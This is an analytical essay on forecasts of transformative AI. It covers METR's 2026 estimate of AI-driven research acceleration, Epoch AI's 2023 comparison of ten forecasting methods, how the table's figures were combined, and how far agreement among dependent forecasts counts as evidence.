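The other new method extrapolates company revenue. The forecaster guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then works out when revenue would reach that level. To project revenue, the method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines an AI's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Revenue reflects whether customers find AI useful, but it also depends on prices and on how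 much compute a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that he adjusted them to fit. But he had chosen all the inputs himself, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The methods also fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, so they could agree even if that model was wrong.

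The group also compared events with its 2027 scenario and found that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

### The surprise in November

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) challenged that model. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its historical rate and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

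Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

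Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (A rate of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Progress now looked five months ahead of the 2027 scenario on this measure, though it had previously seemed slower than in that scenario.

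The authors then tried several ways to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
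| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who had been the most optimistic about speed, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That assumption could fail, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

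Other forecasters were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI automation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling the overall pace would be a bigger change than it sounds:

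1. AI capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. If these matter equally, the researchers' own work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace might require a speed-up of about ten.

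Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra wrote that if the effect compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

### How strong is METR's evidence?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to Cotra, the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the estimate that progress has doubled much better than the claim that AI is the main cause, though the claim about AI matters more to the forecasts for 2027.

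*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Anthropic might simply have benefited from the same training methods as OpenAI, but later. Each company's progress on the ECI had sped up once. OpenAI's roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's doubled in speed only in late 2025.

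This fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. It also partly fits METR's account, since METR accepted that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The difference matters because a better training method might raise the rate of progress once, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising it. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's rate of progress should stay at its new level. A further acceleration in 2027 without much more compute would favour METR's explanation.

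### Results from other companies and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. On the companies' own tasks, the equivalents were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the extended trend.

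This gap is far larger than the factor of two or three that Redwood found, perhaps partly because Naam used an 80% success rate and estimated METR's figure from other benchmarks. Real workloads may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If one task in five is like that, no AI can succeed at more than 80% of the workload. But Naam's evidence of slower growth is harder to dismiss, unless the tasks people gave to AI also became harder.

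AI's poor results on judgement also count against the forecasts for 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI's research taste to match that of the best humans that year. Designing a useful test of AI takes some of that taste, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But the designs can improve steadily before any of them is useful, so this result is only weak evidence of how many years AI will take to match the best humans' research taste.

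### What the trends imply for 2100

These forecasters don't need to assume anything about the second half of the century to get a date in the late 2020s, so their work doesn't directly give a probability that transformative AI will arrive this century. It does show what would have to go wrong for AI to remain far from transformative in 2100.

By Naam's figures, which are the most pessimistic, AI's 80% time horizon on real work is only 12 minutes. Reaching one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder, would take a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings.

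| Time per doubling | Year the time horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 |
| 7 months | 2034 |
| 1 year | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2053 |
| 5.5 years | 2099 |

If AI improves at similar rates on benchmarks and real work, the gap between them delays transformative AI by a few years. Much slower improvement on real work could delay it by decades. But to delay it until 2100, progress would have to stop or become about 15 times slower than METR's recent trend. The main doubt about whether it will arrive this century is therefore whether there is some part of the work where AI won't make this kind of progress at all, and we can't tell that from a trend in tasks that AI is already learning to do.

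Even forecasters with early median dates allow for much later ones. In December 2025 Lifland's median date for full coding automation was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. In August 2026 his colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's chance of nearly 90% by 2035 was too confident and lowered it to 80%. Both forecasts concern coding, where progress is easiest to measure, so forecasts of AI that transforms society should probably allow a greater chance of delay.

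This is also why the forecasts for 2027 affect the expected date more than the probability for the century. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by 2100. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, their forecast implies an 80% chance for the rest of the century. Someone who started with 5% by the end of 2027 and 67% by 2100 would drop only to 65%. Both might also trust the trend less if the 2027 forecasts turned out wrong, but slower progress would still have more than 70 years to reach the same point.

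## Do the methods agree when put side by side?

In January 2023 Epoch AI put ten forecasts of advanced AI into one table, which is still the fullest comparison of the methods. Five came from explicit models and five from the overall judgement of a person or group. Epoch AI's staff rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch AI averaged the ratings to get weights that add up to 1 within each set of five.

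| Forecast | Kind | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Inside-view model | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Biological anchors | Inside-view model | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Growth modes | Outside-view model | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Semi-informative prior | Outside-view model | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | Outside-view model | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
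| **Average of the models** | | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Cotra's personal view, 2022 | Judgement | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Judgement | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Karnofsky | Judgement | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| **Average of the judgements** | | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

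Of the ten forecasts, those from outside-view models all put the probability of transformative AI this century at 21% or less, and those from inside-view models and judgements all put it at 67% or more. The models' average of 54% falls between these two groups, so it doesn't represent any method's result.

The judgements tend to give even earlier dates than the inside-view models. Epoch AI thought most of the forecasters had probably relied on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs, and given base rates little weight. If so, the judgements are partly inside-view forecasts. Some of the forecasters had also read or written the models.

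### The brain emulation forecast

The highest probability among the models is for a different technology, whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. A cheap emulation could do a person's mental work, and its owners could make as many copies as they had computers to run them on.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures to estimate when this might happen. Each simulation works as follows:

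1. It draws at random the level of detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required.
2. It draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then finds the year when that budget buys enough computing power. Future prices follow an S-shaped curve fitted to past data, so improvement eventually levels off.
3. It draws a date within 30 years for the start of serious scanning research, and then the time until scanning works, which is about ten years on average. The time neuroscientists need to turn a scan into a working model varies much more.
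4. Emulation arrives when the computing power, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready.

In Sandberg's simulations, the median date for brain emulation was 2064, but only "if it ever arrives". Computers never became powerful enough in 20% of the simulations. Epoch AI's 88% chance of emulation by 2100 seems to leave these failures out, since its median date is also 2064. Counting them would lower the chance to about 70%. That figure still assumes the neuroscience can be solved, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the chance that it can't.

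The forecast also depends heavily on the curve used for computer prices. With an older set of price data, 51% of the simulations failed, so the chance by 2100 was at most 49%. Robin Hanson complained in Overcoming Bias' *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the curve made prices reach a permanent floor too soon. Sandberg later tried an exponential curve with no floor. The median date moved to 2115 because this curve followed the long-run trend in prices, which was slower than the recent one. A quarter of those simulations reached emulation by 2101, so the chance by 2100 was slightly under 25%. Changing the price curve can therefore move this forecast from the top of the table almost down to the outside-view models.

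Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's main simulations. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the main obstacle is now data about real brains. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in an adult animal, and the best attempt covered half the neurons of a tiny worm for a few minutes. Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human brain emulation is the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with an insect-sized brain, but he thinks it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses his estimate to argue that AGI will probably come first.

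Epoch AI's staff gave the emulation model little weight because current AI progress has little to do with copying brains and because its projections of computing power had not held up. Replacing 88% with 70% would lower the models' average by only about half a percentage point.

### Where the 54% comes from

Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their probabilities:

**P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …**

- P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities from each model.
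- w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, which stand for the chance that each model's assumptions are right.

With the published weights and probabilities, this gives 51% for 2100 instead of 54%. About one point of the difference comes from the weights. The staff's individual ratings for biological anchors average 0.52, but the table gives 0.50. Using the average ratings as weights for all five models gives 52%.

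The rest probably comes from curve fitting. Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the known points of each forecast and averaged the curves. Such a curve usually can't pass through every point. The effect is easiest to see in 2030, where Epoch AI's average is 8%. The highest of the five forecasts for that year is also 8%, and the others are between 1% and 6%, so no plausible weights could produce that average from the published figures.

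The curves also affect individual rows. Samotsvety combined its members' forecasts and got 81% by 2100, while Epoch AI's David Atkinson fitted a curve to each member's forecast before combining them and got 89%. The curve fitted to Karnofsky's forecast gives a 24% chance by 2030, although he said only "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch AI ignored his 2036 figure when fitting the curve, and warned that the result would miss important aspects of his beliefs.

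The choice of weights affects the result much more than the curves do. The published probabilities average about 66% with the first staff member's weights, almost exactly Karnofsky's two thirds, and about 46% with the second's. Across all eight staff members, the averages range from 33% to 68%. Five are below 50%, although two of those are close enough that the fitted curves might put them above it.

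Nearly all this variation comes from how much weight a person gives the inside view. Under Epoch AI's average weights, the two inside-view models get 53% of the weight and have an average probability of about 79%, while the three outside-view models get 47% and average 20%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the outside view to the inside view raises the combined probability by about six points. It reaches two thirds when the inside view has about 80% of the weight.

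One way to understand the weights is to imagine someone who trusts the detailed models if they are sound and otherwise uses base rates. For that person, 54% means roughly an even chance that the detailed models are worth using at all. That would be quite a harsh judgement, but not absurd in 2023, when nobody had yet trained a transformative AI and Cotra's anchors differed by 13 orders of magnitude.

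### Averaging odds instead

Epoch AI used a different rule for the judgements. It converted each probability into odds, P/(1 − P), and took a weighted geometric mean:

**O = O₁^w₁ × O₂^w₂ × …**

The two rules differ most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the chance of something at 10% and 1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, 1:9 and 1:99, gives about 1:30, or a probability of 3.2%.

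Epoch AI used both rules because models and people disagree in different ways. Models start from rival assumptions, and if only one set can be right, averaging the probabilities is correct. People who have each considered all the evidence are not rival hypotheses, so for them Epoch AI followed what it regarded as the best practice for combining forecasters.

The first argument doesn't fit brain emulation very well. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Epoch posted a copy of the review, pointed out that emulation is a separate route to transformative AI, so it could succeed even if the other models were wrong about machine learning. If the routes were independent, a 50% chance from one and a 70% chance from the other would give an 85% chance that at least one succeeded. But many of the other models implicitly include emulation, as one of the review's authors replied, so this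 calculation would count some successes twice. AI that arrived by another route would also reduce the incentive to develop emulation.

Epoch AI warned that its combined forecast was even more sensitive to the averaging rule than to the weights. For this century, its own table suggests the opposite:

| What is combined | Average of probabilities | Average of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by 2050 | 29% | 24% |
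| Models, by 2100 | 51% | 51% |
| Judgements, by 2050 | 57% | 57% |
| Judgements, by 2100 | 85% | 88% |

(All these figures use the published weights and probabilities, without fitted curves.)

For the models, the two rules give similar results for 2100 because the high and low forecasts are about equally far from 50%. The median date is also nearly the same, at about 2098 under both rules if we interpolate linearly between the 2050 and 2100 figures. Epoch AI's warning may still be right about later centuries, where the outside-view models place much of their probability.

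However, small differences in the probability of transformative AI this century shift the median date a lot, because the combined probability rises by only about half a percentage point a year in the second half of the century. Raising the probability from 51% to 54% is enough to move the median from about 2098 to Epoch AI's 2089. The median would be in the 2060s with the third staff member's weights and after 2100 with the fifth's.

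Epoch AI didn't combine the models with the judgements. Another commenter noted that the two groups' median dates are 44 years apart and asked how much weight each group should get. Epoch AI described the models as a way to form a prior and the judgements as what people believe after taking everything into account, so averaging the two would count some evidence twice.

### Would a common target close the gap?

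The ten forecasts concern different events, which distorts the comparison in both directions.

The figures from the semi-informative prior, the insights-based model and the survey are too low for transformative AI, because all three concern harder targets.

The growth-modes figure is too low if the jump in growth comes years after the AI that causes it, and too high if something other than AI could cause the jump.

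Cotra's and Samotsvety's figures are too high as forecasts of change in society, because an AI could meet Cotra's growth definition or pass Samotsvety's Turing test before society changed much.

The emulation forecast is too high even without the failed simulations. Sandberg estimated that an emulation would start to compete economically with human workers once it cost about $1 million. If computing power is the last requirement to arrive, the first emulation would cost between $1 million and $1 billion, and the economic effects might come years later.

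These differences can explain part of the gap between the inside and outside views, but probably not most of it. If Cotra is right to give transformative AI a 78% chance this century and Davidson is right to give AGI 20%, then AGI would still not exist in 2100 in about three quarters of the futures where transformative AI arrived. That is hard to believe, because an AI that greatly accelerated research would presumably accelerate AI research too.

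Karnofsky's forecast is the lowest of the judgements, even though its target, transformative AI, is the easiest to reach. Adjusting for the different targets would therefore widen the gap between his forecast and the survey's.

### Does Karnofsky's figure follow from his sources?

In 2022, two reviewers checked Karnofsky's forecast as part of a competition that invited criticism of influential work. Their *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* concluded that his probabilities were reasonable given the reports he had cited.

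The reviewers tested only three of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's table, because only the survey, Cotra's model and Davidson's prior seemed to give probabilities for particular years. They fitted curves to each forecast's figures for 2036 and 2100, then averaged the curves with more weight on the narrower ones. The survey got 30% of the weight, Cotra's model 65% and Davidson's prior 5%. The average gave a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 40% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. Karnofsky's figures for those years were more than 10%, about 50% and two thirds.

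The result depends heavily on the weighting. Davidson's curve is wide because he thinks AGI may well take centuries, so a rule that gives narrow curves more weight will nearly always favour forecasters who expect AGI soon. That is a poor reason to ignore a sceptic, though the rule makes sense for combining three measurements of the same length made with different rulers. With equal weights, the three reports combined give about 56%.

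A weighted average of two thirds would require giving Davidson's prior about 17% of the weight and keeping the other two in the same proportion. That is close to the 20% the outside view would need for Epoch AI's table to give the same answer. Karnofsky didn't calculate his figure this way, because he used the prior as a burden of proof rather than as a rival forecast. But the reviewers were right to recommend that he explain how much weight each source received, because readers can't otherwise tell how much of his figure comes from the reports and how much from his confidence in the inside view.

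The review is therefore good evidence that Karnofsky represented his sources fairly and that his conclusion was one of several they could support. The reviewers didn't test whether the sources were right.

### The table since 2023

Most of the forecasts now have newer versions, although few of these include a probability for 2100.

| Approach | Epoch AI's 2023 table | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
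| Compute-based model | 2052; 78% by 2100 | About 2030, in Crox's update of Davidson's model |
| Semi-informative prior | After 2100; 20% by 2100 | After 2100; 17% by 2100 when counting calendar years |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2059; 74% by 2100 | 2047, in the 2023 survey |
| Metaculus | 2039; 83% by 2100 | November 2030, in July 2026 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064; 88% by 2100 | Late 2040s if all goes well, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
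| LEAP expert panel | Not included | About 2057; 80% by 2100 |

The compute-based model and Metaculus used to give dates 13 years apart and now give almost the same date. Superforecasters' and experts' probabilities for 2100 were ten percentage points apart in the 2022 tournament and identical in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, though the two questions defined AGI differently.

The gap between the median dates from the compute-based model and from AI researchers has grown from seven years in 2023 to 17 years now. However, the researchers were last surveyed three years ago and might well give earlier dates today. The panel answered in 2026, and its dates are even further from the model's.

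People who follow AI closely now mostly disagree about dates within the first half of the century. In July 2026, Wiblin described a range of views, from people who thought superintelligence might arrive in 2028 to people who thought it was 15 to 25 years away. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail.

The gap between the inside and outside views has not narrowed at all, since Davidson's formula ignores any progress short of AGI.

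### What the comparison supports

The weak claim, that no method gives transformative AI a negligible chance this century, is well supported. The lowest forecast in Epoch AI's table is 15%, and it is for a target harder to reach than transformative AI. Someone who rejected both inside-view models would still be left with a probability of about 20%.

The same table does not support the strong claim that the methods agree transformative AI is likely this century. Seven of the ten forecasts are above 50%, but five of those are people's judgements and another comes from the emulation model, whose probability falls below 25% with a different price curve. Cotra's is the only explicit model in the table with a reasonably stable probability above 50%, and her 78% rests largely on judgement.

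## How much does agreement prove when the methods are not independent?

Cotra's model, Karnofsky, Samotsvety and Metaculus all put the chance of advanced AI this century at two thirds or more. Their agreement is good evidence if they would go wrong for different reasons, because they would then be unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. But it may add little to any single forecast if they would all go wrong for the same reason.

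### Why agreement can be evidence

Philosophers of science have studied this problem since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins wrote about models of animal populations. All such models simplify nature in ways that are strictly false. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those simplifications.

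The philosopher William Wimsatt worked out the arithmetic. If n methods each have a chance p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them do is:

**pⁿ**

If five methods are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a mistake that all five share, all five will be wrong at least 20% of the time, and adding more methods with the same flaw can't bring that below 20%.

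Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the models in Levins's procedure can't be independent, because he wanted them to share a biological assumption. They also argued that deriving a result from several models adds no new observations. Similarly, ten versions of Cotra's spreadsheet could show that her conclusion doesn't depend on a particular growth rate, but not that compute is the right thing to project.

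Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, agrees that the methods in such cases are rarely independent, but thinks independence is the wrong test. On his account, a new method strengthens the case for a result if it would probably have given a different answer had a rival explanation been true. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, which might have been caused by some living force in the pollen. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, which ruled out that explanation even though the two experiments were almost identical.

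One rival explanation for the high figures in the AI forecasts is that the forecasters had all read Cotra's 2020 report. Another forecast by someone who had read it doesn't help rule this out, but the 2016 survey does, because the researchers answered it four years before she published. Another possibility is that Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power misled everybody. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons help rule that out because they don't use his estimate.

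Davidson's prior can't show whether enthusiasm for deep learning explains the high figures, because it would give about 20% whether or not that enthusiasm was justified.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that Schupbach's account suits experiments better than models. A model's output is a fact about the model, so the truth can explain that output only if the model is a good guide to the world, just as your weight explains the number on a scale only if the scale works. Harris concludes that the account fails when models make incompatible assumptions about the same system. Several AI forecasts make such assumptions. In Cotra's model, the arrival of transformative AI depends on compute, while in the insights-based model it depends on discoveries that come at a constant rate. If the two had given the same figure, at least one would probably have reached it by luck.

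### What climate models suggest

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for decades, since they often have many models but no way to check a prediction for 2100. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) examined several arguments for trusting a prediction because the models agree on it. She found that none of the arguments showed that such a prediction was likely to be true, or that the agreement should make scientists significantly more confident in it.

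Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks this is too pessimistic about yes-or-no questions. Agreement on these can count as evidence, but only if each model does better than a coin flip and the errors the models share are not too large. Agreement is little help, though, in choosing between answers that overlap. If every model predicts 2–4°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, their predictions fit both 1.5–4.5°C and 2–5°C, so their agreement gives us no reason to prefer either range.

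This distinction favours Karnofsky's claim about the century over any claim about dates. Whether transformative AI arrives by 2100 is a yes-or-no question, and arrival by 2060 would also count as a yes. However, Dethier can presume that climate models do better than a coin flip because scientists have compared them extensively with the observed climate. Nobody has been able to test a century-long AI forecast in that way.

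The same comparisons also let climate scientists measure how much their models have in common. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) looked at the errors 24 models made in simulating 35 features of the climate between 1979 and 1999. After they removed the average error that the models shared, the 24 contained about as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent models would. When they left the shared error in, one of their two methods gave only three or four.

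Climate models from the same research centre, or with some of the same code, tended to make especially similar errors. But Pennell and Reichler found similarities across all the models, so shared origins were only part of the problem. AI forecasters who have never met could likewise share errors if they rely on the same data and assumptions.

### What five forecasts are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent estimates is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for this effective number:

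**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

- n is the number of estimates, all equally reliable.
- r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 5 estimates | Of 10 estimates | Of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
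| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose five methods each estimate the arrival date with a typical error of 20 years. If the errors are independent, averaging the five dates reduces the typical error to about nine years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the typical error of the average is still about 17 years.

The effect on the probability can be just as large. Moving from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two thirds takes evidence that favours arrival this century by a factor of eight. Five independent methods that each supply a factor of 1.5 would almost be enough, since their combined factor of 7.6 would raise the probability to about 65%. If the methods' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, the combined factor is only 1.7, and the probability rises to about 30%. With that correlation, each method would have to supply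 a factor of nearly five to reach two thirds.

A sixth method with the same correlation of 0.7 would raise the effective number by only about 0.02. A sixth method that was equally reliable but had unrelated errors would raise it by 1, if we weighted it properly. A forecaster looking for more evidence should therefore accept a somewhat less accurate method if its errors are different from those of the existing methods.

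Nobody has measured r for forecasts of transformative AI. That would require a set of similar questions with known answers, and there are none. Broomell and Budescu cite average correlations of 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff who forecast its advertising page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between the experts' estimates. Good estimates would be correlated even if their errors were independent, because they would all vary with the true values.

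Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, comes closer to measuring the correlation used in the formula. He compared the forecasts of 698 experts on 40 panels with the true values and recorded where each value fell within the experts' predicted ranges. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. At that level, five experts count as about two independent ones.

Cooke also found that a panel's agreement did not predict how well it performed. Experts whose ranges agreed more with their colleagues' tended to be more accurate on panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate on inaccurate panels. Agreement was therefore a good sign only on accurate panels, and we don't know whether the AI forecasters are accurate.

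Events since 2020 suggest that r is well above zero for near-term forecasts. Cotra, the surveyed researchers, the superforecasters and the expert panel all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This is weak evidence about r for 2100, partly because one unexpected acceleration could explain all of these errors. But it shows that shared errors don't always push forecasts towards early dates.

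### How the forecasts are connected

*AI Timelines* draws on nine in-depth pieces, six of which are Open Philanthropy's, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out. Karnofsky disclosed that he helped run the organisation. He also wrote that before they had the reports, he and some colleagues already suspected this could be the most important century, and that they wanted to look for fatal flaws in the idea before acting on it.

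People who already found the conclusion plausible chose which questions to study, and their organisation did most of the research. A mistaken assumption could therefore have spread among the reports in several ways, though this doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

Some of the methods share specific numbers. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power was used in Cotra's anchors, Davidson's count of compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu's work on explosive growth. Both of Davidson's reports also drew on Cotra's projections.

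Later forecasters also inherited the framework. Davidson's 2023 model, Crox's update of it and the AI Futures Model all forecast AI by projecting effective compute. Cotra and Kokotajlo both reasoned this way in a written dialogue on LessWrong, using Cotra's report and Davidson's 2023 model as their main examples. Kokotajlo sees his work as building on Cotra's. He once replaced the numbers in her spreadsheet with his own and got a median date of about 2030.

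That exercise shows how far apart two forecasts can be even when they use the same method. It also led a critic to ask whether, if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters start with an intuition and fit the model to it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, but he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

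Models and personal judgement partly overlap. Cotra used her judgement to set the weights in her model, but Epoch AI's table lists the model and her personal view as two forecasts. The three methods that agreed in August 2026 also depended on inputs that one person had chosen, and METR's findings that November surprised the people using the methods.

### The echo-chamber objection

A commenter on Epoch AI's review complained of a "severe echo chamber effect" in most of the forecasts. They said that Cotra and Karnofsky influence each other heavily through conversation, and that their forecasts, like those of Metaculus and Samotsvety, already account for other models, especially biological anchors. The commenter therefore gave much more weight to outside-view forecasts such as Davidson's.

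The first part of this seems right, and it is a good reason not to count the judgements as separate confirmations of Cotra's model. It is a weaker reason to prefer the outside view, because the outside-view models also resemble one another. Davidson's prior, the insights-based model and the growth-modes forecast all ignore what current AI can do, and all assume that a long past without AGI or a new growth mode is a good guide to how much longer either will take. If that assumption is wrong, all three will be too low, so their agreement on 15% to 21% has the same weakness as the agreement among the higher forecasts.

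Other critics suspect that social pressure influenced the conclusions. One suggested that Cotra's median date of about 2050 was early enough to interest people without seeming disreputable, and that if she had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. This critic was describing ordinary motivated reasoning and did not accuse her of deception.

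This is conjecture. The main evidence is that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, opinion around her was moving in the same direction, and she attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. One reply is that she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to pick a convenient number. But her 2022 revision changed several other parts of the forecast, which suggests she had some freedom there. She may also have changed her mind because she learned something from thinking further and talking to well-informed colleagues.

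The suspicion that social pressure affected Cotra's forecast would be hard to disprove, as its proponent admitted. It also doesn't support the usual sceptical conclusion, because any such pressure probably made her date too late. The critics think she was avoiding a result that sounded absurd.

### How good are the replies?

Karnofsky defends the reports mainly by pointing to outside review. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, and specialists in probability and related subjects reviewed Davidson's prior. Carlsmith's report drew on more than 20 published conversations with experts, but Open Philanthropy did not publish formal reviews of it. Roodman's and Muehlhauser's reports had no outside review.

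Some of the reviewers worked on AI safety, including Rohin Shah, who was at DeepMind, and Hobbhahn, who had a grant to research it. But the reviewers of Davidson's reports included Hanson and Garfinkel, who had each published a different account of how economic growth speeds up. Karnofsky wrote that some reviews contained significant disagreements, though he thought none showed that a report contradicted a clear consensus.

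Review can catch mistakes in reasoning before they spread to other reports, but it does much less to make the forecasts independent. A reviewer who finds Cotra's argument reasonable hasn't separately estimated when transformative AI will arrive. The reviewers also couldn't supply data that didn't exist, such as a good measurement of algorithmic progress in language models.

A better reply is that Open Philanthropy published figures that didn't suit its co-chief executive's conclusion. Davidson's 20% is less than a third of Karnofsky's figure, and an organisation steering its researchers towards a number would be unlikely to publish this one. However, Karnofsky used Davidson's prior only as a burden of proof, so it could be low without contradicting him. Its publication is good evidence that Davidson was free to reach his own answer, but weaker evidence of how Karnofsky weighed that answer.

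The survey is the clearest case of outside evidence. Its respondents were published researchers who were not chosen for their views on transformative AI. Most had probably thought little about the subject. That makes each answer less reliable, but it also means few respondents are likely to have taken their answers from the forecasting literature.

Finally, people may agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Broomell and Budescu found that experts' estimates become more similar when the information they use is more closely related, even if they all use it sensibly. If AI is improving quickly, forecasters should notice and revise their estimates in the same direction. It can therefore be hard to tell from agreement alone whether forecasters are well informed or repeating one another's views.

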